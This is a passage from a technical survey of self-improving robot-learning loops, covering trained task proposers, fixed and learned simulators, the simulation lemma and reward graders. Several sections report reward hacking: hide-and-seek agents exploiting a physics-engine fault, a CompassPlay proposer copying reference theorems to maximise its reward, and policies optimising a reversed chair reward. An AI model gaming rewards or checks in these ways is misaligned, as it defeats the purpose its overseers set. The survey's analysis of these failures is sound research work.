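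The generator and solver start as copies of the same small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. In each round, the generator trains first on 2,000 of its own tasks, and the frozen solver attempts each task eight times to estimate $p$. The generator is then frozen and writes 10,000 candidate tasks. A program removes duplicates and tasks on which the solver's answers don't reliably match the generator's, keeps 2,000, and sorts them from easy to hard. The solver then trains on those. The main experiment ran for three rounds.

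For comparison, Acikgoz and colleagues ran a version in which the generator never trained and simply answered prompts, and several others.

| Version | Average score on five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 24.85 |
| Generator and solver share one set of weights | 30.42 |
| Separate frozen generator | 41.65 |
| Trained generator, no reward for difficulty | 43.54 |
| Trained generator, full reward | 47.84 |

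Training the generator was worth 6.19 points. This is a useful gain, but the solver had already gained 16.80 points with a frozen generator, or about 73% of the total. Most of the improvement therefore came from practising on generated tasks at all. (The averages need some caution. The five benchmark scores listed for the full version average 47.29, not 47.84, and on that figure training the generator was worth about 5.6 points.)

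Without the difficulty reward, the trained generator beat the frozen one by less than 2 points, so that reward accounts for most of the benefit of training the generator. Sharing weights between the two roles did much worse than freezing the generator. Acikgoz and colleagues conclude that the roles need separate weights because their training signals conflict. That may hold for tool use with a small model, but it isn't a general rule, since Absolute Zero shares weights and still improves.

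The generator's tasks became more complex, as intended. In the first round, a typical task was one sentence long and needed one call to one tool. By the third, a single task could ask for a flight and a hotel under five constraints, and require two functions with eleven parameters in total and a check-in date that depended on the flight's arrival.

The frozen generator in this test was weak, though. It had only 1.5 billion parameters and didn't adapt its prompts to the solver's results. RoboGen's GPT-4 is much stronger, and SimCoder's prompts do include results. Training the generator might add less than 6 points over either of those, but Tool-R0 doesn't test this.

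Acikgoz and colleagues also extended training to five rounds. The smaller models gained most in the first round, peaked at around the third, and then levelled off or declined slightly. A 3-billion-weight model kept improving slowly through all five. They suggest that small models reach their limit sooner, after which the generator and solver settle into a balance where neither makes the other improve. This fits the results, but five rounds is a short run, and the larger model had gained only 4.5 points by round three. The later section on ceilings considers whether a trained proposer can lift such a limit.

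### How R-Zero's proposer lost its variety

Under the difficulty reward, the proposer can keep producing one kind of problem if that kind earns a high reward. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) studied this weakness in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* by running R-Zero for five rounds on models with 4 and 8 billion weights.

Nearly all of the damage happened between the first and second rounds. The measure of difficulty, which is on the scale of the solver's accuracy, jumped from 0.50 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.71 to 0.92 for the larger one. The useful range was 0.3 to 0.7, so most new problems had become too easy to train on. By the last round, only 6.4% of the larger model's problems were in that range. The number of distinct kinds of question stopped growing at about the same time.

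Self-BLEU, the word-overlap score from the RoboGen comparison, stayed flat throughout, so it didn't reveal the collapse in the proposer's variety. R-Zero penalizes problems that share too many words with others in the same batch, but this didn't prevent the collapse. GenSim had a milder version of this problem without training its proposer. Its new tasks drifted towards the kinds already common in its library, and "color-coordinated" pick-and-place tasks crowded out those with ropes or piles.

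Dineen and colleagues' remedy, vocabulary dropout, randomly blocks the proposer from using 15% or 25% of its tokens (words or pieces of words) in each batch, apart from a few that the format requires. The blocked set changes with every batch, so the proposer can't keep using the same template.

After five rounds of ordinary R-Zero, the larger model's solver averaged 39.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, only half a point above the untrained model's 38.9%. With 25% dropout, it averaged 43.8%. Much of that gain comes from small competition sets on which scores vary a lot between runs, so its exact size is uncertain. For the smaller model, ordinary R-Zero raised the average from 30.1% to 38.3%. Adding dropout raised it by another point at 15% but lowered it by nearly two points at 25%.

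A separate test supports the view that the problems themselves were better. Dineen and colleagues took the final sets of problems from the larger model's runs, kept only those whose answers GPT-5-mini could confirm, and trained a fresh 4-billion-parameter model on each set. The model trained on the dropout problems reached 41.3%, compared with 38.2% for the one trained on the ordinary problems.

Learning to set mathematics problems did not make the larger proposer better at solving them. It scored 38.8% after ordinary training and 38.4% with dropout, slightly below where it started. Pairing the larger proposer with the smaller solver also barely helped (38.8% against 38.3%). These results cast some doubt on the hope, mentioned earlier for RoboGen, that a stronger task proposer will automatically produce a better-trained robot.

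### Rewarding tasks for what they teach

One task can be much more useful practice than another with the same success rate. Suppose we only want a robot to heat soup, and its policy succeeds half the time at opening microwave doors and half the time at stacking blocks. The proposer would earn the same reward for either task.

*CompassPlay* (2026) replaces the difficulty reward with an estimate of how far a task would move the solver towards chosen skills. It uses gradients. A model's loss on an example is a number for how badly it does, and the gradient of the loss lists how that number would change with a small change to each weight. Let $g(x)$ be the solver's gradient on a proposed task $x$ with a verified solution, and $g_{\text{ref}}$ its gradient on a set of reference problems that represent the target skills. One small training step of size $\eta$ on the proposed task would lower the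 loss on the reference problems by about $\eta\,\langle g(x), g_{\text{ref}}\rangle$. A task could score well on this product just by having a large gradient, so the reward keeps only the agreement in direction:

$$r(x) = \frac{\langle g(x),\, g_{\text{ref}}\rangle}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{ref}}\rVert}.$$

The score is 1 when practice on the task would change the weights in exactly the same direction as practice on the reference problems, 0 when the directions are unrelated, and negative when they conflict. Only tasks that the solver sometimes solves are eligible, so intermediate difficulty is still used as a filter.

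The main experiment used Absolute Zero's coding tasks with a 7-billion-parameter model. The reference set was 32 mathematics problems, which the proposer never saw.

| Training | Coding benchmarks | Mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6% | 40.5% |
| Solver only | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Absolute Zero's difficulty reward | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| CompassPlay's reward | 58.4% | 50.4% |

As in Tool-R0, most of the gain appears without any reward for the proposer, about 71% of it in coding and 76% in mathematics. In the solver-only version, the proposer is unrewarded but not frozen, because one model plays both roles and its proposals shift as the solver learns. That version also had a single run, while the two below it had three. In mathematics, the difficulty reward did no better than leaving out the proposer's objective.

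CompassPlay's advantage in mathematics is about as large as the variation between its runs, but its advantage in coding is more reliable. Its gradients also take extra time to compute. With equal computing time, its lead over the difficulty reward shrinks to about 1 point in coding and 0.7 points in mathematics.

The method failed when the proposer could see the reference. In a second experiment, models proposed and proved theorems in Lean, a language whose proofs can all be checked by a program. Each proposal started from a theorem that the solver had already proved, and that theorem's proof supplied the reference gradient. The surest way to match the gradient's direction is to propose the same theorem again. By round 75, 96% of the eligible proposals were near-copies, many with only the names changed.

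Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty brought copying below 0.5%. With the proposer trained this way, the solver needed 40% less computing time to prove as many theorems as it had by the end of training with the difficulty reward. Its own final total was 2,031 of 3,323 theorems, compared with 2,010 for the difficulty reward. *CompassPlay* reports only one run of each method in Lean, so a difference of 21 theorems means little.

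FOSA's score has the same purpose, but it comes from training the policy on each task, which is more reliable than a gradient estimate and much slower. FOSA also measures progress on the proposed task itself, whereas CompassPlay measures it on other problems chosen in advance.

### What carries over to robots

The proposer's reward carries over most easily, because it needs only a success rate. ALMA already flies its current policy on candidate arm movements before choosing among them, and it could use the same flights to train the proposer. A trained proposer would get no reward for impossible tasks, such as RoboGen's printer with the fixed tray, and should gradually stop proposing them.

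The experiments take much less computation in text, however. To score one Tool-R0 task, the solver writes eight short answers and a program compares them with the expected call. A RoboGen task needs a scene, physics and a success test. RoboGen also trains a separate network for each sub-task, so no existing policy could attempt a new sub-task, and $p$ would be close to zero for nearly all of them. Training a policy first takes two to three hours. At that rate, the 2,000 tasks in a single round of Tool-R0's generator training would take 4,000 to 6,000 hours on RoboGen's eight processor threads. A single general policy that can attempt unfamiliar tasks, like those that Yu and Liu trained, would save much of this time.

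Explorer-Zero comes closer to a robot's situation. One of its test environments is ALFWorld, a simulated household in which a model finds, carries and heats objects by typing commands. The proposer first explores the house, then carries out its own task, and a program saves the resulting state. The solver starts from the same initial state and succeeds if it makes the same changes. The saved state is both a success test and proof that the task is possible, and producing it takes no human labour.

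With 4-billion-parameter models, Explorer-Zero beat the strongest competing method, which used a fixed, prompted model as its proposer, by 18.67 percentage points in ALFWorld. Besides training the proposer, Explorer-Zero gives the solver partial credit for finishing parts of a task, so the margin isn't due to proposer training alone.

In ALFWorld, opening a microwave takes one typed command. But a robot arm has to find the handle and pull it along an arc, so a proposer that had to demonstrate its own tasks would need the skill that the policy is supposed to learn. The developers could instead edit the scene file so that the bowl is already in the microwave, and save that as the target. This would give a success test but no proof that the arm can get the bowl there, which matters because most of FATE's unchecked tasks were infeasible.

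Errors in the rest of the loop would also affect a trained proposer more. It would earn the full reward of 1 for a task whose faulty success test passes half of all attempts at random, or for a task where a door opens half the time because the simulator's friction is wrong. A frozen proposer may propose such a task by chance, but a trained one would learn to propose more of them.

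## The simulator, fixed or updated

A simulated door with the wrong friction will still have the wrong friction after a million steps of practice. At each step, which usually covers a few milliseconds of simulated time, the physics engine uses the friction value to compute how the door moves, but it doesn't change that value.

The engine stores the position and velocity of every rigid object and joint in the scene. When the policy produces an action, ordinary code converts it into forces at the robot's motors. The engine then checks which shapes touch or overlap. For each contact, it computes a force that keeps the two objects from passing through each other, and a friction force that resists sliding. Finally, it adds up all the forces and applies Newton's second law:

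$$v' = v + h\,M^{-1}(f + f_{\text{contact}}), \qquad x' = x + h\,v'.$$

$x$ and $v$ are the positions and velocities, $h$ is the step length, $M$ holds the masses, $f$ covers gravity and the motors, and $f_{\text{contact}}$ covers contact and friction. The next state is $x'$ and $v'$.

Contact between objects is the hard part of simulation. Real surfaces deform slightly where they meet, but a physics engine typically treats them as rigid or lets them overlap a little. It also tends to simplify detailed shapes so that it can check for overlap faster. A common friction rule limits the sideways force to a fixed multiple of the force pressing the surfaces together, but real friction also varies with dust, moisture and wear. Dough and cloth have no fixed shape, so an engine has to divide them into many particles or small cells and compute how neighbouring pieces push on each other. Smaller pieces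 give a better approximation but take longer to compute.

Practice doesn't correct the simulator's errors, because it adjusts only the policy's weights $\theta$. To correct the simulator's parameters $\psi$, someone would have to compare the simulated next state with the real one, which the loop never produces. Suppose a real microwave door has a latch that needs a sharp tug, but the developers modelled only the hinge. The policy learns a gentle pull and earns the full reward every time, so nothing in the recorded data shows that the latch is missing.

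Engineers can correct an engine from outside the loop. In system identification, they measure how real objects move and adjust the engine's parameters until the simulated motion matches. *Rollback* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this only tunes the parameters of a fixed model. It could correct the hinge's friction but couldn't add a latch that the model lacks.

### Exploiting an error in the engine

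If the policy happens to produce a movement that earns reward only because of a fault in the simulator, reinforcement learning strengthens that movement as it would any other skill.

In OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiments, two teams of simulated agents learned by playing against each other. The seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls of the hiders' shelters. The hiders then learned to remove the ramps from the play area altogether by exploiting the way the simulator's physics engine handled contact. This worked very well in the game, but it would be useless against real ramps because it depended on the engine.

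A robot's policy would then succeed in simulation and fail in a real kitchen. More training could make this worse, because the policy would become better at exploiting the simulator's fault.

### How much a small error can cost

The simulation lemma bounds how much errors in a simulator can distort the apparent quality of a policy. Lobel and Parr (2024) credit it to Kearns and Singh (2002) in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*.

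The lemma concerns a policy's value, which is its expected total reward, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The discount $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. If no single reward exceeds $R_{\max}$, no value exceeds $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$.

Let $V$ be the value of a policy in the real world and $\hat V$ the value of the same policy in the simulator. Suppose the rewards differ by at most $\epsilon_R$ in any situation, and the probabilities of the next state differ by at most $\epsilon_P$ in total variation. (Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the simulator and the real world give to any set of outcomes.) Then

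$$\lvert V - \hat V \rvert \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_P\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The first term adds up a reward error of $\epsilon_R$ at every step. In the second term, the simulator sends the policy to a wrong next state with a probability of at most $\epsilon_P$, and the mistake can cost at most the value of the whole future, $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. This can happen at any step, which contributes another factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. (Lobel and Parr state the lemma for rewards between 0 and 1, while *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) gives a version with $R_{\max}$. Both measure the transition error on a scale twice as large, so their formulas contain an extra factor of one half.)

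Take $\gamma = 0.99$, $\epsilon_P = 0.001$, $\epsilon_R = 0$ and $R_{\max} = 1$. The bound is

$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.001 \times 1}{(0.01)^2} = 9.9,$$

out of a maximum value of $1/0.01 = 100$. A simulator that is wrong about one step in a thousand can therefore misstate a policy's value by almost a tenth of the maximum. With this discount, roughly the next 100 steps matter, which is about three seconds for a robot that acts 30 times a second. A hundred chances of one in a thousand come to about 10%.

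Lobel and Parr construct a worst case, in which every error ruins everything that follows. In the real world, the policy stays in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step. In the simulator, it has a 0.001 chance at each step of falling into a state that gives no reward forever. The gap between the two values is then 9.0. The original formula gives 9.9 because it keeps counting errors after the simulation has gone wrong, and it greatly overestimates the gap when errors are larger. At $\epsilon_P = 0.02$ it gives 198, which is impossible when values run from 0 to 100, while Lobel and Parr's improved formula gives 66. A real robot can often recover from a mistake, and errors in opposite directions may partly cancel, so the usual gap should be smaller still.

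The lemma compares one policy in two worlds, but training chooses the policy that does best in the simulator. Lobel and Parr show that this policy can fall short of the best possible one by up to twice the gap, or about 18 in this example. The gap counts twice because the simulator can score the best real policy too low and the chosen policy too high, as it would if the chosen policy exploited a fault. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from their result that a more careful analysis won't narrow the gap, so any improvement has to come from how the simulator learns.

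The most useful version of the lemma for the rest of this section is in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023). It has an extra factor of 2, but it uses the average error over the states that the policy visits in the simulator instead of the largest error anywhere. The same simulator can therefore be accurate for one policy and inaccurate for another. As a policy trains, it visits different states, so the average error can grow even if the simulator doesn't change.

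The numbers are hard to apply directly to a physics engine. If an engine places a bowl one millimetre from where it would really land, and both outcomes are certain, the total variation is 1, its maximum, because the outcomes don't overlap. Yet the mistake may be harmless. The lemma is more informative when only a few outcomes matter, such as whether the gripper holds the bowl or drops it.

### Domain randomization

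Developers can't know the exact friction of every door a robot will meet, so they often train the policy on a range of values. In domain randomization, a program draws new values at each attempt for settings such as friction, mass, lighting, camera position and sensor noise. A policy that succeeds across the whole range has a fair chance of succeeding on a physical robot, provided the real values fall within that range. A simulator error that exists at only one setting also helps the policy less.

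Randomization can't add an effect that the engine leaves out. If the engine doesn't model latches, the program can vary hinge friction so that the policy practises on stiff and loose doors, but the policy never practises on a door with a latch.

In *ANYTASK*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combined generated tasks with randomization and tested the policies on a physical arm. A person names a family of tasks, such as pick-and-place, and describes the robot and its workspace. A language model then proposes the tasks, using objects from a database, and writes the code for each scene and its success check. Human programmers wrote the basic skills that this code can call, such as grasping.

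For the test on the physical arm, Gong and colleagues generated eight tasks, including lifting a banana and putting a strawberry into a closed drawer. A language model wrote a plan for each task as a short program, and a vision-language model reviewed simulated attempts and revised the plan. The program then produced 1,000 demonstrations per task in the physics engine. The team also supplied a skill for opening drawers for the drawer tasks. A separate policy for each task learned to imitate the demonstrations.

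RoboGen's policies receive exact object positions, while AnyTask's receive a point cloud, a set of 3D points measured by depth cameras. AnyTask omits colour and degrades the simulated clouds to imitate the faults of real depth cameras. It shifts and rotates them by up to 1 cm and 2 degrees, blurs the depth by about 3 mm, and adds false points, mostly near the edges of objects.

The policies then ran on the physical arm without any training on real-world data. Each policy had 30 trials with objects in random positions, and the average success rate was 44%. This is fairly good evidence that practice on generated tasks in a fixed simulator can teach skills that work outside it, at least for simple table-top tasks.

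The sim-to-real gap probably doesn't explain all of the failures, because many policies trained on the same kind of demonstrations were already unreliable in simulation. On a larger set of simulated tasks, such policies succeeded in 42.0% of attempts at lifting, 40.7% at pick-and-place, 29.3% at pushing and only 2.0% at stacking. The tasks differ, so subtracting one result from the other wouldn't measure the gap. Gong and colleagues say domain randomization and the design of the policy network are critical for transfer, but the 44% alone doesn't show how much either contributed.

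### Simulators made of weights

Unlike a physics engine, a learned simulator, or world model, has weights that training can adjust. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift in how researchers use these models. They first used them mainly to check candidate actions, and later to train policies inside them. More recently, some groups have begun to train the simulator and the policy together.

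Most of these simulators generate video. Given the last few camera frames and the robot's next few actions, the model generates the frames that should follow. The policy receives those frames and chooses more actions, and the cycle repeats. (Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which generates the virtual worlds where an agent called SIMA 2 practises, works in a broadly similar way.)

The simulator generates new frames from the ones it has already generated, so small errors build up. Luo and colleagues replayed the recorded actions of failed attempts to remove a block from a Jenga tower in their simulator. The average pixel error rose from 6.8 in the first quarter of each replay to 11.8 in the last.

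Robot datasets also consist mostly of successes, because people collect them for imitation. According to *XPACE* (World Model Team, XPENG Robotics, 2026), a simulator trained only on successful demonstrations may predict success even when the actions are wrong. *World-VLA-Loop* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026; not the Explorer-Zero team) reports this problem in Cosmos-Predict 2, a widely used video model, which often showed the robot grasping an object that the gripper had narrowly missed. A policy that practised in such a simulator could earn its reward without learning to grasp.

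### Policy and simulator in alternation

*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tried to correct these errors by alternating between training the policy and refining the simulator. Its main experiments use LIBERO, a benchmark of table-top tasks that itself runs in simulation. LIBERO serves as the real world that the learned simulator has to imitate.

The policy, OpenVLA-OFT, is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. In the main comparison, it had first learned from a single demonstration of each task.

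1. The starting policy makes 1,500 attempts at a set of ten tasks in LIBERO, and the system records the video and the actions.
2. These recordings train a video generator with about 5 billion weights to predict the frames that follow an action. A small separate network learns to recognise success in a frame and serves as the grader.
3. The policy trains inside the learned simulator by reinforcement learning. Some attempts start from recorded frames just before the point where the policy tends to fail, so the simulator has fewer frames to generate before the important part.
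4. The improved policy makes another 1,000 attempts in LIBERO.
5. The new recordings refine the simulator, and the policy continues training in the refined version.

Step 4 matters because the improved policy moves differently from the old one, and the first simulator, which learned from the old policy's attempts, has few examples of the new movements. Jiang and colleagues' plots show that before the refinement, the success rate inside the learned simulator could keep rising while the rate in LIBERO lagged behind. Afterwards, the two curves agreed better. This is an example of the over-optimism that the lemma allows for, although it occurred in a learned simulator and not a physics engine.

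To separate the effect of better-matched data from that of more data, they compared several versions on two of LIBERO's sets of tasks.

| Version | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | 50.0% |
| Simulator trained on 1,500 attempts by the starting policy | 75.8% |
| Simulator trained on 2,500 attempts by the starting policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 attempts by the starting policy, then 1,000 by the improved one | 82.5% |
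| As in the previous row, but every simulated attempt starts from the beginning | 79.7% |

Another 1,000 attempts by the old policy added 1.7 points, while the same number by the improved policy added 6.7. With the amount of data held equal, the refinement was therefore worth 5 points, but a fixed learned simulator had already produced about 79% of the total gain. With trained task proposers, most of the improvement also came before the proposer began to learn.

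On physical robots, the average success rate over three tasks rose from 51.1% to 80.0% on a Franka arm and from 15.5% to 28.9% on a less precise Piper arm, with 30 trials per task. WMPO, an earlier method that also trains in a learned simulator, reached 64.5% and 18.9%. So practice in generated video can carry over to physical robots, but these tests compare complete systems and don't isolate how much the refinement contributed. The 5-point figure comes from LIBERO, where the recordings brought the learned simulator closer to another simulator rather than to reality.

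### Three other designs

In Yang, Lin and colleagues' *RISE* (2026), the simulator is trained before the loop begins and stays fixed while the policy improves. It trains first on two large robot datasets, then on recordings of the target tasks, which include human demonstrations and the policy's successful and failed attempts. A second network estimates from a frame how close the task is to being finished.

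Each practice run starts from a recorded frame. The policy proposes a short series of actions, the simulator generates the result, and the second network scores the progress. To limit accumulated errors, the system runs these steps at most twice before returning to a recorded frame. The policy then trains on the scored actions and the recorded data.

On three physical tasks with a two-armed robot, RISE reached success rates of 85% for sorting bricks on a moving conveyor belt, 85% for packing a backpack and 95% for closing a box. The same policy reached 35%, 30% and 35% after training on demonstrations alone. RECAP, a method that learns from the recorded data without a simulator, reached 50%, 40% and 60%. Practice in a fixed learned simulator therefore appears to have added 35 to 45 percentage points over learning from the recordings alone.

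In a brick-sorting test, Yang and colleagues varied the share of recordings in the training data. The success rate was 5% when recordings made up a tenth of the data, 50% at six tenths and 30% at nine tenths. They conclude that a substantial amount of real data is still essential, and warn that the simulator can produce physically implausible results in situations that were rare in its training data.

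World-VLA-Loop updates its simulator between rounds of policy training. The simulator predicts the next frames and whether the attempt has succeeded. It learns from successes and near-misses, starting with 35,000 recordings from a physics simulator, and adapts to each new task with about 50 successful and 50 failed attempts. After each round, the improved policy runs in its target environment, and the simulator then trains on the new successes and near-misses.

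The first round raised the success rate on two physical tasks, placing a cup and pushing a cube, by 23.4 and 13.3 percentage points. After two rounds the gains were 36.7 and 26.6 points, so the second round added 13.3 points to each. The second round included more policy training as well as the new simulator, so this figure probably overstates what the simulator's update added. The simulator still predicted success or failure correctly in only 78% of cases for the cube, compared with 94% for the cup.

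Rollback has the shortest delay between real attempts and changes to the simulator. One physical robot keeps running the latest policy while other computers train the policy in a learned simulator. The simulator can return to an earlier moment in a real attempt and test a different continuation from exactly that point, which a physical robot can't do. If one continuation succeeds more often than another, its first action gets a better label, and the policy trains on these labels. Meanwhile, Rollback repeatedly uses recordings from the robot to retrain a small set of weights added to the simulator.

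For comparison, Luo and colleagues ran the same system with the simulator frozen after its initial training.

| Task | Frozen simulator | Updated simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Removing blocks from a tower | 64.67% | 69.33% |
| Tossing a ball into a bucket | 26.67% | 40.00% |

The difference in block removal is 7 successes in 150 trials, which could easily be chance. However, the robot also removed more blocks in a row before failing, an average of 2.60 instead of 1.90. Ball tossing gives stronger evidence. The policy started at 25.56%, and practice added about one percentage point in the frozen simulator and more than 14 in the updated one. A throw depends on exactly when the gripper opens, so the policy may learn almost nothing useful from a simulator that models the release slightly wrong.

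Luo and colleagues also checked the simulator directly on a third task, sliding stones towards a target as in curling. Updating the simulator reduced its average pixel error on 64 recorded episodes from 19.52 to 12.96. But those episodes were part of the data used for the updates, so the lower error shows a better fit to that data and is weaker evidence of accuracy on new shots.

They rebuilt RISE with their own simulator and found that it beat RECAP by 1.5 to 3.3 points on their three tasks, far less than the 35 to 45 points that Yang and colleagues measured. A rival team's version may be weaker than the original, and the tasks and simulators were different. Still, the benefit of a fixed learned simulator seems to depend a lot on the task.

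| System | Does the simulator change while the policy improves? | Real data it learns from | What the update adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnyTask | No, it is a physics engine | None | No update |
| RISE | No | Robot datasets and task recordings made beforehand | No update |
| WoVR | Yes, between two stages of policy training | Attempts by the starting policy, then by the improved one | 5 points over equal data from the starting policy, in LIBERO |
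| World-VLA-Loop | Yes, after each round | Demonstrations and attempts by each improved policy | 13.3 points in the second round, including more policy training |
| Rollback | Yes, repeatedly during training | Demonstrations and continuing attempts by one robot | 4.7 points in block removal, 13.3 in ball tossing |

### New real data

The systems that update their simulators correct them using information from outside the simulator. A simulator trained only on its own generated video would be learning to match its own predictions. If it omitted a door's latch, the latch would be missing from every frame, and nothing in the training data would show that the door opens too easily. More generally, if a loop starts with a set of real recordings $D$, everything it computes from them, including the simulator, the policy and any generated video, can contain no more information about the real world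 than $D$ and the knowledge its designers built in.

The simulator in *XPACE* trains partly on frames it has generated, which makes its longer predictions more accurate. The generated frames serve as the starting point and recorded videos remain the targets, so the simulator learns to continue from its own imperfect output. This makes better use of the old recordings but adds no new facts about friction or contact. A simulator can therefore improve for a while on the data it already has, but it needs new observations of the real world to correct errors that those data don't reveal.

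These loops therefore no longer run entirely on computers, as RoboGen's does from the proposed task to the trained network. Before World-VLA-Loop or Rollback updates its simulator for a physical task, a robot has to attempt that task. Luo and colleagues note that every real attempt occupies the robot and requires a person to reset the scene. The requirements can be modest, since Rollback needed only one robot and about eight hours of training to improve at each task, although it also used 48 high-end processors.

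Updating the simulator would take more work if a language model chose the tasks, as it does in generative simulation. In RISE, WoVR, World-VLA-Loop and Rollback, people chose a few tasks in advance and set them up for the robot. AnyTask generated more than 400 tasks in simulation but tried only eight on the physical arm. Updating a simulator for all of them as Rollback does would require finding the objects and building each scene on a real table. Some corrections would presumably carry over to other tasks, since a simulator that has learned how one drawer sticks should predict other drawers better. But WoVR, World-VLA-Loop and Rollback tested their policies on the same tasks that supplied the new data, so their success rates don't show how far corrections carry over.

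## The reward functions and success checks

Every success rate in the last section depends on a rule for what counts as a success. This rule, the grader $r_\tau$, is an easily overlooked part of the loop, alongside the task proposer, the simulator and the policy. Training searches for the policy weights that maximize the reward from $r_\tau$, so changing the grader changes the resulting policy even if the tasks, physics and training algorithm stay the same.

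Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, measured how large the difference can be. They trained the same policy on a physical robot arm by reinforcement learning, for 6,000 steps per task, and changed only the source of the reward. After each attempt, either a person marked success or failure, or a vision-language model scored the video from 1 to 5. The two models were Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model for robotics, and the team's own RoboReward 8B.

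| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so a difference of 10 points means little, but chance can't explain the gap between 10% and 75%. The grader was at fault for the 10% result, though that figure alone could suggest that the policy couldn't learn the task. The scoring formats also differed, but that probably doesn't explain the gap. Lee and colleagues found that policies in simulation learned faster from a model's graded scores than from its pass-or-fail verdicts.

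### Three kinds of grader

In RoboGen, a language model writes reward code that scores the simulator's state at every step. The code is fast and always gives the same score for the same state, but it may not express the task correctly.

A programmed success test also reads the simulator's state, but it usually returns only pass or fail. Researchers write these tests by hand for benchmarks, where they know each task in advance. AnyTask uses programmed checks too, but a language model writes them.

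A vision-language model grades a task from video and a written instruction, so it needs no new code for each task. This matters if a language model keeps inventing tasks. It can also grade tasks on physical robots and in learned simulators, which don't provide exact positions to check. Video games pose a similar problem, and the next section covers the scoring rubric for SIMA 2.

### The chair that unfolded

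Wang and colleagues had an expert inspect the sub-tasks and reward functions that GPT-4 wrote for 155 RoboGen tasks. Six tasks, or about 4%, had faulty supervision. The reward for correcting a clock referred to a variable that didn't exist. The rewards for washing hands, knocking on a door, and carrying an object through a door didn't capture the intended behaviour. The rewards for folding and unfolding a chair each encouraged the opposite action, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the same confusion about joint angles that spoiled some of the scenes.

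An undefined variable normally stops the program, so someone will notice. The chair's reward runs without any error. To see what it does to the policy, let $q$ be the position of the chair's joint, from 0 (folded flat) to 1 (fully open), and suppose GPT-4 has the two ends reversed. With the same form as the reward for the trash-can lid, and without the term for the gripper's distance, the written and intended rewards for folding are

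$$R_{\text{written}} = -5\,\lvert q - 1\rvert, \qquad R_{\text{intended}} = -5\,\lvert q - 0\rvert .$$

Since $q$ lies between 0 and 1, the written and intended rewards always add up to $-5$, so each point the policy gains on the written reward lowers the intended reward by one point. The following example uses invented numbers for a chair that starts half open.

| Stage of training | Final $q$ | Written reward | Intended reward | Written success check |
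|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | −2.50 | −2.50 | Fail |
| Middle | 0.70 | −1.50 | −3.50 | Fail |
| End | 0.95 | −0.25 | −4.75 | Pass |

The policy has learned to open the chair, even though the training curve looks healthy. The success check doesn't catch this because it uses the same reversed angle. More computing time makes the result worse because RoboGen keeps the highest-scoring of its eight runs, which here is the one that opened the chair furthest.

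Anyone watching the video would notice the mistake immediately, but Wang and colleagues describe checking learned skills on a large scale as an unsolved problem and suggest that models that handle images might help. To measure how reliably RoboGen learns, they had a person watch videos of the trained policies, testing only tasks with correct supervision. Those tasks include unfolding the chair, which had a success rate of 50%, although the failure analysis lists its reward as reversed. Perhaps the team had corrected the reward before that test.

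### Rewriting the reward after training

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, used the results of training to improve reward code. Their system works as follows:

1. GPT-4 reads a task description and the simulator's source code, and writes 16 candidate reward functions.
2. Reinforcement learning trains a policy with each candidate that runs.
3. A separate function, $F$, scores each trained policy on the actual task.
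4. A program summarises in text how $F$ and each term of the best reward changed during training.
5. The next prompt contains the best reward function and this summary, and asks GPT-4 for 16 improved versions.

Eureka goes through five rounds and repeats the whole search five times, so one task can require up to 400 training runs. Its rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. Rewriting was better than trying more candidates, since two rounds of 16 candidates did better than 32 first attempts. The summary also helped, since the average score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6% when the prompt included only the values of $F$.

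The prompt carries the best reward code and its summary from one round to the next. The search ends with a reward function and the policies trained on it. GPT-4's weights don't change, and neither does $F$, which the benchmark's designers supplied. On 20 of the tasks, $F$ was a programmed success test. Eureka therefore improves the reward function by checking it against a fixed grader. If $F$ had the chair's angles reversed, Eureka would find better and better rewards for unfolding the chair.

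Ma and colleagues acknowledge that $F$ may not match what people want. In one experiment, they replaced the automatic summary with a person's comments on how a simulated humanoid ran. The humanoid then ran a little slower, but a large majority of 20 people who compared videos preferred its gait.

RoboGen can't simply adopt Eureka's method, because Eureka needs an $F$ for every task, and nobody has written one for a task that a language model has just invented. A vision-language model could replace $F$ if its judgments were reliable enough.

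### How often video graders are wrong

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such models on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of them with real robots. The teams that made the recordings also labeled them, and about three quarters of the failures were unintentional. Each model was scored on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures it labeled correctly. Guessing scores 0.5.

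| Grader | Average over sources | Easiest source | Contact-rich assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Guardian (trained to detect robot failures) | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| RoboReward 8B (trained to score robots) | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.50 |

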